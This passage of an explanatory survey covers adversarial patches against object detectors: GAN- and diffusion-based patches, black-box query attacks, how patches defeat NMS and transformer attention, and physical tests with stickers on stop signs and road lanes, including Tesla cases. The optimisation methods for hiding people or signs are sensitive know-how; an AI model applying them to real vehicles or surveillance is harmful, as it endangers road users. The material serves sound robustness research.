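The first generators used for this came from generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains two networks against each other, a generator that produces pictures and a second network that distinguishes them from real photographs. The trained generator turns a short list of numbers, the latent vector z, into a picture. *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) describes how Hu and colleagues used such a generator in 2021. They started from a random z, generated a picture, pasted it into photographs and ran the detector. They carried the gradient back through the detector and the generator and updated z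 instead of the pixels. The generator stayed fixed, so the patch tended to remain a plausible picture of, say, a dog. If z moves too far from the values used in training, the picture becomes abstract, so Lapid and colleagues kept every number in z within fixed limits.

Requiring a patch to look natural usually makes it weaker. Lapid and colleagues compared Hu's white-box method, which uses a generator to keep the patch natural-looking, with Thys's, which has no generator. On Tiny-YOLOv3, a small detector, average precision (AP) for "person" fell from 1.00 to 0.17 with Hu's patch and to 0.08 with Thys's. On YOLOv5s the figures were 0.36 and 0.26. Hu's patch was the stronger one on SSD, another detector, so the effect of requiring a natural look varies between models.

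They also asked 40 people to rate how natural the patches looked. On a rescaled score, their own patches averaged 72%, Hu's averaged 60%, and those credited to Thys and colleagues in the paper's chart averaged 15%. The ranking of the two GAN methods is unreliable because each method had only three patches, and Hu's ranged from 25% to 100%.

More recent attacks use diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it over many steps until a picture appears. Many of these models work on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent code, which a decoder then turns into pixels. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) describes a simple method that adds an optimised offset to the latent code, penalises large offsets, and leaves the decoder unchanged so that its output still looks realistic. *Adversarial Diffusion Across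 Modalities* (2026), a survey, lists several variants that intervene at different stages of the process.

*BadPatch* (Wang, Ma and Jiang, 2024) lets the attacker choose the starting picture. Its program runs the diffusion process backwards to find a noisy latent code from which the model can rebuild that picture almost exactly. It then shifts the code within a fixed limit, removes the noise again, pastes the result onto people in photographs, and uses the detector's response to choose the next shift. The program goes back only 25 of the usual 50 steps, because over all 50, small changes to the code grew until the picture lost its meaning. Calculating the exact gradient through every step would take too much memory, so the program skips part of the network and uses an approximation. Wang and colleagues say their patches rival or surpass the best unnatural ones.

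*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) reports that realistic patches and black-box patches have typically been less successful or less feasible, but claims a 99.83% success rate for a patch that is both realistic and black-box. The same comparison gives a 99.98% success rate for making the model output the attacker's chosen label. That rate can't be higher than the overall success rate if both figures count the same images.

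### When the attacker sees only the output

Without the model's weights, the attacker can't calculate its gradient, but one option is to build a substitute model. In *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025), the researchers queried the target detector repeatedly, trained a "shadow" model on its outputs, and computed patches on that model as in a white-box attack. This worked clearly better than using a substitute that hadn't been trained on the target's outputs.

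Attackers can also improve the patch by querying the target directly, which is much easier if the target returns scores. If a change lowers the correct label's score from 0.9 to 0.6, an attacker who sees only the top label may learn nothing, because the label stays the same. Label-only methods, such as the one in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), have to search for the point at which the label flips. That attack makes faint changes to the whole image instead of adding a patch.

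With scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by trial and error. Lapid and colleagues add small random changes to the latent vector, generate a patch from each version, and query the detector. The estimate is

$$g \approx \frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

where εᵢ is the i-th random direction, σ the size of the change, n the number of tries and Lᵢ the resulting loss, which here is low when the detector misses people. Suppose the program raises one number by 0.1 and the loss is 0.70, then lowers it by 0.1 and the loss is 0.60. The estimate is (0.70 − 0.60) / (2 × 0.1) = 0.5, so the loss rises with this number and the attacker should reduce it.

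This gets harder as the number of values grows. A colour patch of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, while the latent vector had only about 120. After 110,000 queries, the latent search lowered AP on Tiny-YOLOv3 to between 0.23 and 0.33, depending on the settings. The same kind of search over pixels lowered it only to about 0.80. A transformer-based detector was more robust, with an AP of 0.57 under the best attack. Lapid and colleagues did not print any of these patches.

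In *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026) search over pixels but attack one photograph at a time. Their program, PatchBandit, starts with a small patch and divides the photograph into a grid of possible positions. In each round it estimates the most promising position from features such as the distance to the object, with some randomness so that it keeps trying other positions. It then tries random changes to the patch there, uses the resulting scores to update the pixels, and enlarges the patch after several rounds without progress. The attack counts as a success only if the object's score drops by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or lower in the plain image. They require this in the plain image because an average over simulated views can improve while the detector still detects the object in the actual photograph.

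PatchBandit succeeded on 77.5% of images with YOLOv5, 89.7% with Faster R-CNN and 59.1% with YOLOS, a transformer-based detector. The median patch covered about 8% of the image for YOLOv5 and under 1% for Faster R-CNN. Without the features that guide placement, success on YOLOv5 was about the same, at 78.9%, so the gain probably comes from another part of the method. Adding simulated views raised the median number of queries on YOLOv5 by almost half.

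The paper gives that median as 1,079 queries in one place and 49 in another. The two figures agree if 49 is the number of rounds, with 22 queries per round and one extra query at the start, and the same arithmetic works for Faster R-CNN. The attack would then need about a hundredth of the 110,000 queries that Lapid and colleagues used, whereas the paper claims less than a thousandth. Even this comparison overstates PatchBandit's advantage, because Lapid's patch has to work on many photographs and PatchBandit's on only one.

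MohajerAnsari and colleagues also printed a patch and put it on a bottle. YOLOv5 classified the bottle as a chair from 40 cm away and as a television monitor from a slightly different angle. When they moved the patch to two other bottles, YOLOv5 still detected a bottle both times, with confidence scores of 0.41 and 0.81, but put the bounding box in the wrong place.

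## Why can a small pattern make a detector miss a whole object?

A detector calculates each box's score from a large part of the image, often including pixels well outside the object. A patch can therefore lower the score below the threshold in many ways. But most detectors propose several boxes for each object, and the patch has to lower the score of every one below the threshold for the detector to miss the object.

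### Spare boxes

Suppose a detector with a threshold of 0.5 draws three boxes around one person, and the boxes overlap almost completely.

| | Box A | Box B | Box C | What the detector reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.61 | Person, from box A |
| Patch lowers A | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.61 | Person, from box B |
| Patch lowers A and B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.61 | Person, from box C |
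| Patch lowers all three | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Nothing |

Without a patch, non-maximum suppression keeps box A and deletes the other two as duplicates. If the patch lowers only A's score below the 0.5 threshold, A is removed before non-maximum suppression runs, and B is kept instead. A hiding attack therefore has to push the scores of all three boxes below 0.5.

Real detectors have far more candidates. Faster R-CNN first computes a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that summarise what each part of the image contains. It then proposes nine boxes at every position on the grid, in three sizes and three shapes. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) put the total at about 20,000 in *DPatch*. They also took the toaster patch that Brown and colleagues had optimised only against classifiers and pasted it into a photograph. Faster R-CNN still recognised all the other objects.

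### Which loss attacks which stage

In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that an attack on one stage of a detector often fails because the other stages compensate. Their program, TriPatch, minimises a weighted sum of three terms, plus a penalty that keeps the patch smooth and its brightness moderate.

| Term | Quantity it averages | Stage it targets |
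|---|---|---|
| Confidence | $c_n$, for "person" boxes above a cut-off | Scores and threshold |
| Position | $\text{IoU}(B_n, B^*) \times c_n$ | Box coordinates |
| Suppression | $\log(1 + e^{\text{IoU}(B_i, B_j) - \tau}) \times c_i c_j$, for pairs of high-scoring boxes | Non-maximum suppression |

Here c is a box's confidence score, B is a predicted box, B* is the true box, and τ is the overlap above which non-maximum suppression deletes a box.

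Lowering the confidence score is the most direct way to make a detector miss an object. In many YOLO versions, this score is an objectness value multiplied by a class probability, so an attacker can lower either or both. If box A's 0.92 is 0.96 × 0.96, cutting each factor by 30% brings the score down to 0.45. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, attacked the two factors separately on YOLOv2. Mean average precision (mAP), the average of AP over all object classes, fell from 0.76 to 0.55 when they attacked the class probability and to 0.58 when they attacked objectness, though the objectness attack ran for eight times as many steps. The newer YOLOv8 has no objectness value, so attackers have to target the class scores, according to the review *Adversarial Patch and Camouflage Attacks on Aerial Object Detection*.

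The position term is meant to move boxes off their objects. If a box 100 pixels wide and 200 high slides 40 pixels sideways, its IoU with the true box drops to 0.43. AP then counts both a missed person and a false box. But an alarm triggered by any "person" box would still go off, so shifting boxes is a poor way to hide from it.

Non-maximum suppression on its own can't hide a person either, because it deletes a box only when a higher-scoring one overlaps it. At worst, a badly placed box with a high score deletes a well-placed one. Yan and colleagues say their suppression term spreads the boxes out or makes them overlap enough to delete each other. The formula rewards only spreading them out, which makes the boxes more likely to survive. For a pair scored 0.92 and 0.88, reducing the overlap from 0.8 to 0.2 lowers the term from 0.69 to 0.45 (with τ at 0.5), while halving both scores lowers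 it to 0.17. The term probably works mainly as a second penalty on confidence.

In a test on YOLOv5, removing any one of the loss's three terms weakened the attack. This fits the idea that every stage matters, but all three terms contain the confidence scores, so removing one also weakens the loss's effect on those scores. The patch trained with all three terms cut AP to 0.06 on YOLOv5 and 0.28 on Faster R-CNN, compared with 0.13 and 0.39 for the patch by Thys and colleagues. These figures treat the detector's output without a patch as correct. The two methods differ in more than their losses, so the three-part loss may explain only part of the difference in AP.

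### A patch that doesn't touch the object

A convolutional layer computes each of its outputs from a small square of the layer below, often 3 by 3. After two such layers, an output depends on 5 by 5 pixels of the image, and after three on 7 by 7. This area, called the receptive field, grows much faster when detectors also shrink the feature map between layers. In YOLOv2's last layer, it spans the whole image, according to Saha and colleagues. This improves accuracy because an object's surroundings help identify it, but it also means a patch in the corner can affect the score of a box on the other side of the picture.

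Liu and colleagues exploited this with a 40-by-40-pixel patch in the top left corner of each photograph. They optimised the patch as if it were the only object in the image, so that the detector would find it and ignore everything else. Faster R-CNN's mAP fell from 0.75 to under 0.03, and YOLO's fell from 0.66 to under 0.02.

Those numbers are a misleading guide to printed patches. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, point out that the DPatch program did not keep pixel values between 0 and 1, so its patches contained colours that no image can have. When they repeated the method on YOLOv3 with valid colours, mAP fell only from 0.55 to 0.40. They suspected that the objective was the problem, because the patch sits in one cell of YOLO's grid, and once the detector recognises it, the loss is low even if the detector still finds everything else.

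Lee and Kolter instead maximised the detector's ordinary loss on the real objects, so every cell covering an object contributed to the loss. Their patch, placed at random positions in the image, lowered mAP to 0.14. When they printed it on ordinary paper and held it up to a webcam, YOLOv3 stopped detecting objects elsewhere in the picture. The patch had less effect on distant objects, and some confident detections remained.

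Saha and colleagues did not count false boxes on the patch, because these would also have lowered mAP. The patch covered just under 6% of the image, and they used only photographs in which it touched no object of the target class. The drop in mAP from 0.76 to 0.55 in their class-probability attack therefore came from objects the patch did not touch. A white square or a square of random noise in the same place had no effect.

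The drop in AP varied a lot between classes. It was about 0.35 for trains and 0.34 for aeroplanes but only 0.05 for dining tables. Trains usually appear on rails and aeroplanes against the sky, so YOLOv2 may rely more on the background to detect them, though the experiment didn't test this. In street scenes, where the patch was usually above the traffic, AP fell from 0.59 to 0.32 for cars and from 0.52 to 0.34 for people.

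To test whether the attack really depended on the receptive field, the researchers built a version of YOLOv2 whose later layers could not combine neighbouring positions. Its mAP was 0.60 with or without a patch optimised against it. This is strong evidence that the patch works through the wide receptive field. It also shows what that field is worth, since the ordinary YOLOv2 scored 0.77 on the same photographs without a patch. (Some provable defences limit local influence in a similar way.)

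### What attention changes

A transformer doesn't need many layers to bring distant parts of an image together. In DETR, a convolutional network first computes a feature map, and each position on the map becomes a token, a list of numbers describing that part of the image. The model then computes three further lists from each token: a query, a key and a value. Token i gives token j the weight

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m} e^{\,q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}}}$$

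where q is a query, k a key and d the length of these lists. The output for token i is the average of all the values, using these weights. The model calls this step attention.

The exponentials make it easy for one token to take most of the weight. Suppose an image has 625 tokens and a query matches them all equally well, with an exponent of 0. Each token gets 0.16% of the weight. If a patch raises the exponent for its own token to 10, that token gets 97% of the weight and the other 624 share the remaining 3%.

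In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) designed a patch to do this for every query at once. This is possible because the queries in a trained transformer tend to lie close together, so a key that moves towards one query moves towards most of them. The researchers put the patch in the top left corner of 100 photographs and ignored any boxes that mostly covered it. With the larger of two convolutional networks, the patch reduced DETR's mAP from 0.54 to 0.02 while covering less than 0.64% of the image.

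| Detector | Study | Share of image covered | mAP without patch | mAP with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | Saha and colleagues | under 6% | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| YOLOv3 | Lee and Kolter | about 4–8% | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| DETR, smaller network | Lovisotto and colleagues | under 0.64% | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| DETR, larger network | Lovisotto and colleagues | under 0.64% | 0.54 | 0.02 |

The rows use different photographs and counting rules, and Saha's patches each targeted a single class, so the table can't be used to rank the detectors. It does suggest that an attack through attention can work with a much smaller patch.

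An attacker who ignores attention does much worse. With an ordinary loss on DETR's output, a patch of the same size lowered mAP only to 0.32 on the larger network. Lovisotto and colleagues trace this to the gradient. In most of the layers they examined, the part that passes through the attention weights was roughly 20 times smaller than the part through the values, so the optimisation did little to change where the model attends. They argue that earlier studies overestimated the robustness of transformers for this reason.

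DETR also outputs one box per object, without the spare boxes in the first example, so an attacker may have fewer boxes to defeat. This could help explain why a DETR-type detector did worst in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, though nobody has isolated this effect there.

Many newer detectors use deformable attention, in which each query reads only a few positions that the model selects, so one token can no longer draw attention from every query. *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches* (Alam, Tarchoun and colleagues, 2023) found that attacks on ordinary vision transformers did not transfer to deformable ones. Its attack instead used two patches, one of which redirects the model's attention to the other, which carries the pattern that causes the error. Distance matters with ordinary attention too. *Localized Query Attack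 Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a patch disturbed attention most in its own neighbourhood, so its attack placed the patch on the object and targeted the object's tokens.

Attention is also vulnerable without a patch. *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) made faint changes to whole images that disrupted attention around the objects. DETR's mAP fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while random noise of the same strength left it at 0.40. The mAP of a detector with deformable attention fell from 0.57 to 0.01. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) likewise concludes that attention gives a detector no extra protection.

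It is less clear whether transformers are weaker than convolutional networks overall, and most direct comparisons use classifiers. Lovisotto and colleagues used a corner patch covering 0.5% of the image to cut the accuracy of ViT-B, a vision transformer, from 85% to 0.1%, and that of ResNet50, a convolutional network, from 81% to 49%. They add that a patch in the centre might hurt the convolutional network more. *Patch-Fool* (2022) reports that the ranking depends on how strongly the attack changes each part of the image and how many pixels it changes there.

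In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) found that transformers are more robust than convolutional networks when ordinary damage such as noise affects part of an image, but less robust when an adversarial patch does. *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023) attributes both results to attention, which can ignore a damaged area but is easily drawn to a pattern computed to attract it.

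### Why the pattern carries so much weight

This explains how a patch's influence reaches a distant box, but researchers disagree about why a small square of odd colours has so much influence.

One answer is that networks learn real but fragile clues that people don't use. Ilyas and colleagues argued for this in 2019 with an experiment. They altered pictures faintly until a network gave the wrong label, such as "cat" for a dog, and then trained a new network on the altered pictures with the wrong labels. The new network could recognise cats in ordinary pictures, so the faint changes must have contained something also found in pictures of real cats. On this view, a patch concentrates such clues in a small area.

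*Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (2021) provides related evidence from transformers. It describes training a model on images cut into blocks, with the blocks shuffled or individually rotated. The model could still learn useful features from these images, but relying on those features made it less robust. However, shuffling destroys an object's overall shape and keeps its texture, so this result fits the next explanation equally well.

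Geirhos and colleagues proposed in 2019 that convolutional networks rely on texture more than shape. Such networks tend to label a picture of a cat with elephant skin as "elephant". A flat printed patch can't change the shape of a person or a car, but it can add plenty of texture. Lee and Kolter noticed zebra stripes in their optimised patch, which fits this idea. It fits less well with the first explanation, since people also use stripes to recognise zebras. The texture theory is in some doubt, though. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled experiments by Burgert and colleagues in which networks relied mostly on local shape, to a degree that depended on their training and the kind of image.

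The remaining explanation is that a network adds up the outputs of many units, so a few very large values in one place can outweigh everything else. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022), a survey, describes patches for classifiers as producing features more salient than those of the real objects. The best evidence in a detector comes from Lovisotto and colleagues, who traced the effect of their patch on DETR to a single token. They also suspected that unusually large values from the convolutional network make DETR's first attention layer fragile.

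However, a salient patch doesn't always make a detector miss other objects. The toaster patch was salient enough to take over a classifier, but it left Faster R-CNN's other detections intact. An attack also doesn't need a dominant spot. The most damaging of Jayasundara's attacks on DETR was designed to spread attention evenly over the whole image.

The first two explanations concern what a patch contains, and the third concerns how a small area can outweigh a large one. More than one could be true, because a patch could succeed through fragile, texture-like clues that produce very large values. Saha's experiment with a smaller receptive field can't show which are correct, since all three imply that a patch has no effect on a box whose receptive field doesn't include it.

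Other experiments could help distinguish these explanations. If patches contain real clues, a network trained on patched images with the wrong labels should learn to recognise the genuine objects, as in Ilyas's experiment. This would be easier to try with a patch that makes a detector report a false object than with a hiding patch, which only has to make the detector report nothing. If patches work through texture, a patch should still work after someone cuts it into blocks and shuffles them. If they work through a few oversized values, limiting how much any one location can contribute should stop the attack even when the network keeps all its learned features.

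One result counts against texture as a full explanation for transformers. According to *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023), Gu and colleagues found that shifting a patch by a single pixel, which leaves its texture unchanged, could sharply reduce its success because it no longer lined up with the blocks into which the model divides the image.

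## Do stickers on road signs fool real cars?

Altered signs and road markings have fooled a few production cars, but most attacks that work on a research model fail on a real car. One group tested 30 combinations of attack, sign and recent car model, and 28 had no effect. This may be partly because many cars store a sign in memory once they detect it, which makes it harder to hide a real sign but easier to plant a false one.

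### Black and white stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed stickers that made a classifier read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. They had full access to the classifier, and their method, RP2, minimises

$$\lambda \lVert M \cdot \delta \rVert_p + \text{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\big[J\big(f(x_i + T_i(M \cdot \delta)),\, y^*\big)\big]$$

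δ is the change to the sign, M is a mask that confines it to certain areas, and y* is the wrong label the attacker wants. J is the classifier's loss for that label, and T shifts and turns the change to match the sign's position in photograph x. The first term keeps the change small, and NPS is a version of the non-printability score. The average covers real photographs of signs at different distances, angles and light levels, as well as simulated variations, because the researchers thought simulation alone might miss some physical effects.

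They also used the program to help decide where to put the stickers. They first ran it on the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured changing only a few pixels, and noted where the changes clustered. They then limited the mask to those areas, shaped it to resemble graffiti, and ran the optimisation again.

The researchers trained two classifiers as targets. LISA-CNN recognised the 17 most common signs in a US collection with 91% accuracy. GTSRB-CNN, trained on German signs with US stop signs swapped in, reached 95.7%. In the stationary test, they photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60° to the side. In the drive-by test, they filmed with a phone from a car that approached from about 250 feet at up to 20 mph, and ran the classifier on every tenth frame. They counted an attack as successful only when the classifier gave the altered sign the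 intended wrong label and had classified the unaltered sign correctly.

| Alteration to the stop sign | Classifier | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster covering the whole sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | LISA-CNN | 67% | not reported |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

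Some of these attacks succeeded by only a small margin. From 5 feet away and 45° to the side, LISA-CNN gave "speed limit 45" a probability of 0.37 and "stop" 0.31.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the researchers cropped every image to the sign by hand, whereas a car has to find the sign itself. When they used random crops that contained most of the sign, the classifiers gave the intended label less often, in 70% of cases for LISA-CNN and 60% for GTSRB-CNN, though they still misclassified the sign 90% and 100% of the time.

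### The objection from a moving car

In the same year, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) that an altered sign might fool a detector at one distance but not throughout a car's approach. They printed small stop signs with changes spread over the whole surface. From half a metre away, YOLO detected 29% of the signs altered by one method, compared with 65% of the plain ones. From 1.5 metres, it detected 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the plain ones, so the alteration made almost no difference.

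They also attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it in a Lincoln with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely misread the altered signs. It once mistook a sign for a sports ball, but only for two frames. They argued that a car that took a majority vote over recent frames would still make the right decision.

However, Lu and colleagues computed each change for a single picture, without expectation over transformation, so their failure is weak evidence about patterns designed to survive a change of view. YOLO also missed most of the plain signs at 1.5 metres, so the attack could cause few additional misses at that distance.

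The same group's follow-up, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), tested Eykholt's signs on YOLO and Faster R-CNN and found that they fooled neither detector. The paper attributed the difference to the neatly cropped images in the original experiment and said there was no evidence that any physical pattern could fool a detector across the full range of views. Within two months, however, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, built physical stop signs that fooled both detectors, though only with large changes to the sign.

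Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) gave the clearest reply in *ShapeShifter*. They attacked Faster R-CNN by raising the score of the wrong label in all its proposed regions at once and averaging over simulated views. They altered only the red part of the sign, so people could still read the white lettering.

For the road test, they put each altered sign beside an ordinary one in a car park and drove towards the pair at 5 to 15 mph. Faster R-CNN detected the ordinary sign in every frame.

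| Label the attacker wanted | Frames | Read as "stop sign" | Read as the wanted label | Other result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 1 | 190 | nothing detected in 214 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 0 | 161 | nothing detected in 284 |
| Any wrong label | 367 | 0 | – | "bird" in 6, nothing in 361 |

Across all three drives, the detector recognised the altered signs in only one of 1,217 frames. This result contradicts the claim that distance always ruins the pattern, at least when the attacker has the model.

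The signs worked poorly against other detectors, though. Chen and colleagues tested seven of them on 15 indoor photographs of each sign. Six of the seven detected a stop sign in all 15 photographs of the sign designed to produce any wrong label, and the seventh did so in 12. The "person" sign was more effective, but four of the seven still detected a stop sign in at least 11 photographs.

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) extended Eykholt's method to detectors. It describes posters and stickers that hide a stop sign from a detector, and stickers that make a detector report a stop sign where there is none.

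*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) questions why an attacker would bother with stickers. Putting a bag over a stop sign or knocking it down takes far less skill, and a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway because the wind blows some over. This is a good argument against treating stickers as a new kind of danger, but it is weaker for stickers that pass as graffiti, because people would probably report a bagged sign sooner than one with graffiti.

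### Teslas from the 2010s

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. Its altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a production car's sign reader in real driving, even though the attackers had no access to the model. Two other demonstrations, both on Teslas, received much more attention.

In March 2019, Keen Security Lab, a security team at the Chinese company Tencent, published *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*. The team attacked the lane recognition in Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, on a Model S 75. At first they found it robust, according to Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course*, presumably because Tesla had trained it on broken and partly hidden lane lines. But a system that can recognise a lane from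 partial markings can also detect one that isn't there. Three small stickers on the road were enough to make the car steer into the opposing lane.

The Tencent attackers had root access to the Autopilot computer, running software version 18.6.1, according to their summary, quoted in Schneier's *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*. They could therefore study the system from the inside, which an ordinary vandal could not. Tesla replied that the lane attack was not realistic and that drivers were expected to take over if the car failed to recognise a lane, as InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane* reports. A later survey, *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), describes experiments besides Tencent's in which Autopilot followed a fake lane into oncoming traffic.

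In 2020 the security company McAfee made a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. The researchers began with computer-generated stickers and found that a small piece of black tape was enough. With cruise control on, the cars accelerated toward the false limit. MIT Technology Review reports that both cars sped up by 50 mph, but Futurism's *Cruise Uncontrolled* says they drove at up to 50 mph.

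The fault affected Teslas built between 2014 and 2016 with the EyeQ3 camera system, made by the supplier Mobileye. McAfee could not reproduce it with Mobileye's newer camera, and the newest Teslas of the time no longer used Mobileye or seemed to read speed signs at all, according to Dark Reading's *Researchers Fool Smart Car Camera with a 2-Inch Piece of Electrical Tape*. Mobileye responded that self-driving cars would use crowd-sourced maps and other data as well as cameras (Fortune, 2020). That may be true of future cars, but it doesn't address the finding that cruise control in these Teslas acted on a misread sign.

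### Four recent cars

Each of these demonstrations involved one system, and the researchers had good reason to publish a success. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested several published attacks on four cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference. They did not say which four of these five models they used: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. One of the cars read only stop signs, two read only speed limits, and one read both.

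Wang's group chose the three published hiding attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests: the detector version of RP2, a 2019 method by Zhao and colleagues, and a 2022 method by Jia and colleagues. None had public code, so the group rebuilt them with advice from the original developers. They computed each attack on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and printed the results as stickers for a stop sign and a 25 mph sign. The six attack versions and five pairings of car and sign made 30 combinations.

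They drove each car past each sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed to know about it, which is before reaching a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign. The signs were there only for the test, so the cars could not have relied on map data to display them.

Two of the 30 combinations worked: RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN, and Zhao's method computed on YOLOv5. Both hid the stop sign on all three runs from the car that could read both kinds of sign. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer. Jia's method had the best previous record, with 89.8% in its own paper and a success against one unnamed commercial car, but it failed in all ten of its combinations.

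Three runs can't rule out an attack that works occasionally. An attack that works half the time would still fail all three runs one time in eight. But all 28 combinations failed every time, so it is very unlikely that many of them work that often. The tests also don't show what would happen at night, in rain or at normal driving speeds.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too high because it counts every car sold by five brands, although the group tested only one model from each of four of them.

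### What a car remembers

To find out why so many attacks failed, Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars reacted every time as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, so these cars evidently stored the sign and its position until they had passed it.

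Hiding a sign is harder if the car stores the signs it detects, because the attack has to work every time the car could store the sign, while an attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once. Suppose a car has five independent chances to store a sign, and either attack succeeds half the time at each chance. The real sign stays hidden with a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%, while the false sign is stored with a probability of 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

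Wang and colleagues put this into a formula that also works with attack rates measured over longer stretches of road:

$$H = \prod_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{\,d/(nvt)} \qquad A = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - a_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

H and A are the probabilities that a hiding attack and an appearing attack, respectively, succeed against the whole system. The approach to the sign has length d and is divided into n equal stretches. On stretch i, the hiding attack works in a share hᵢ of the frames and the appearing attack in a share aᵢ. The car travels at speed v and needs time t to memorise a sign, so the exponent is the number of opportunities it has to memorise the sign on each stretch.

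The researchers printed the attacks again, measured them outdoors on public detectors, and applied the formula over a range of speeds and memorisation times.

| Hiding attack | Detectors | Average over frames | With sign memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | the one it was made for | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Zhao's method | the one it was made for | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Jia's method | the one it was made for | 47.5% | 5.2% |
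| Average of all three | six others | 39.1% | 12.6% |

An average over frames can mislead. RP2, for example, hid the sign almost perfectly between 20 and 30 metres away, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where the car sees the sign clearly. The result also depends heavily on t, the time the car needs to memorise the sign, which nobody has measured below one second. With RP2's rates at 30 mph, the formula gives a 15% chance of hiding the sign if t is one second, but only 2% if t is half a second.

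Zhao's appearing attack, by contrast, reached 87.6% on the detector it was made for and 64.2% on the six others once the formula included memory. It had looked weaker than his hiding attack when measured frame by frame. Some refinements also add little once memory is included. Nesting a small pattern inside a larger one, so that the attack works both close up and far away, raised RP2's appearing rate by 22 percentage points per frame but only from 98.2% to 100% with memory.

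But memory can't be the whole reason the attacks failed on the cars.

| Car and sign | Remembered the sign | Attacks that hid it |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop | no | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2, stop | yes | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2, speed limit | yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3, speed limit | yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4, speed limit | yes | 0 of 6 |

All six attacks failed on the one car without this kind of memory, and the only two successes were against a car that had it. Poor transfer to an unknown model explains this pattern at least as well. The formula also treats each chance as independent, but a pattern that fools a detector at 15 metres is probably more likely than average to fool it at 14. If so, the formula underestimates how often hiding attacks succeed and overestimates how often appearing attacks do. The direction of the effect seems secure, but the estimates of its size are rough. Wang's group didn't test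 appearing attacks on the cars, so nobody knows whether making a car detect a false sign is as easy as the formula predicts.

For a misread speed-limit sign like McAfee's, the outcome depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. If it does, the attack only has to work on the last stretch before the sign. Otherwise, only the first reading matters.

### A patch made for several detectors

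Poor transfer is the attacker's main problem, and one remedy is to compute a patch on more than one detector. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called AdvAD. AdvAD minimises a weighted sum of the losses from YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and adjusts the weights as it goes so that the detector with the larger loss doesn't dominate. It also blanks out random parts of the patch during optimisation to spread the effect over the whole pattern.

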